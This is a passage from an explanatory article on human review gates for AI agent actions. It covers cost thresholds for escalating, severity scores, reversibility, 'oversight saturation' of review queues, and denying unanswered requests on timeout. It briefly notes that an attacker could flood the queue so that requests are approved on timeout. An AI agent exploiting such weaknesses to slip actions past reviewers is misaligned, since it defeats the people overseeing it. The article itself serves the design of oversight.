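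Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating a safe action and 50 to letting through an action that the gate should have blocked. If every escalation carries a penalty of 1 and the reviewer is always right, escalating is worthwhile when the chance that the action should be blocked is above 2%. That threshold rises to about 12% if the reviewer catches only 17% of the actions that should be blocked, and to 40% if the reviewer catches 5%.

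A tired reviewer is a poor safeguard against an action with a 10% chance of disaster, so the team should use a sandbox, a backup or an outright block rather than let the action run unchecked. The answer also depends heavily on the chosen costs, as Turan acknowledges. A team might reasonably set the cost of losing its customer data at 10,000 rather than 50.

Severity scales can help people agree on a ranking, but the scores don't measure how much worse one outcome is than another. On the 0-to-10 scale that Anthropic used to grade real sessions, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking all of a company's source code scores 10. The leak could easily be hundreds of times worse, so multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity score would understate the difference.

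Reversibility also affects when a person needs to review an action. If a team has a tested backup, an agent can change files immediately and a person can review the changes in a batch later, starting with the riskiest. Payments and customer emails are harder to undo, so a person should review those requests before the agent acts. An action counts as reversible only if someone would notice the mistake while they can still undo it.

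### What to do when the queue is full

If agents send 20 requests an hour and a reviewer can judge 15 properly, 40 requests will be waiting after eight hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and notes that the problem grows with the number of agents. Even if each agent sends a reasonable number of requests, one person may have to answer them all.

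A harness can hold the extra requests while the agents work on something else. This is the best choice when the action matters and can wait. The harness should put requests for the potentially most harmful actions first and deny any still unanswered after a set time, because the situation may have changed since the agent asked. It can deny low-value requests immediately, leaving the agent to find another way or skip the step.

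Adding reviewers works if they divide the requests and understand the projects. To keep each reviewer at 50 requests or fewer, a team would need 18 people for the 867 requests in the example, but only two for the 57. Each of the 18 would still see about one dangerous request among 48, so adding reviewers would reduce each person's workload without making the alerts more precise.

The rule that unanswered requests are denied matters most when the queue is full. Approving requests on timeout would let actions through when reviewers are least able to check them, and an attacker could get approval by filling the queue and waiting. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms share the principle that an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

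Holding or denying a request can also cause harm, as it did for the patients who waited for their antibiotic or blood thinner. If an agent needs permission to restart a failed server, the request should go straight to someone on call, and then to a second person if the first doesn't answer. For emergencies that can't wait that long, the team can write a narrow allow rule in advance, such as one that lets the agent restart that server once.
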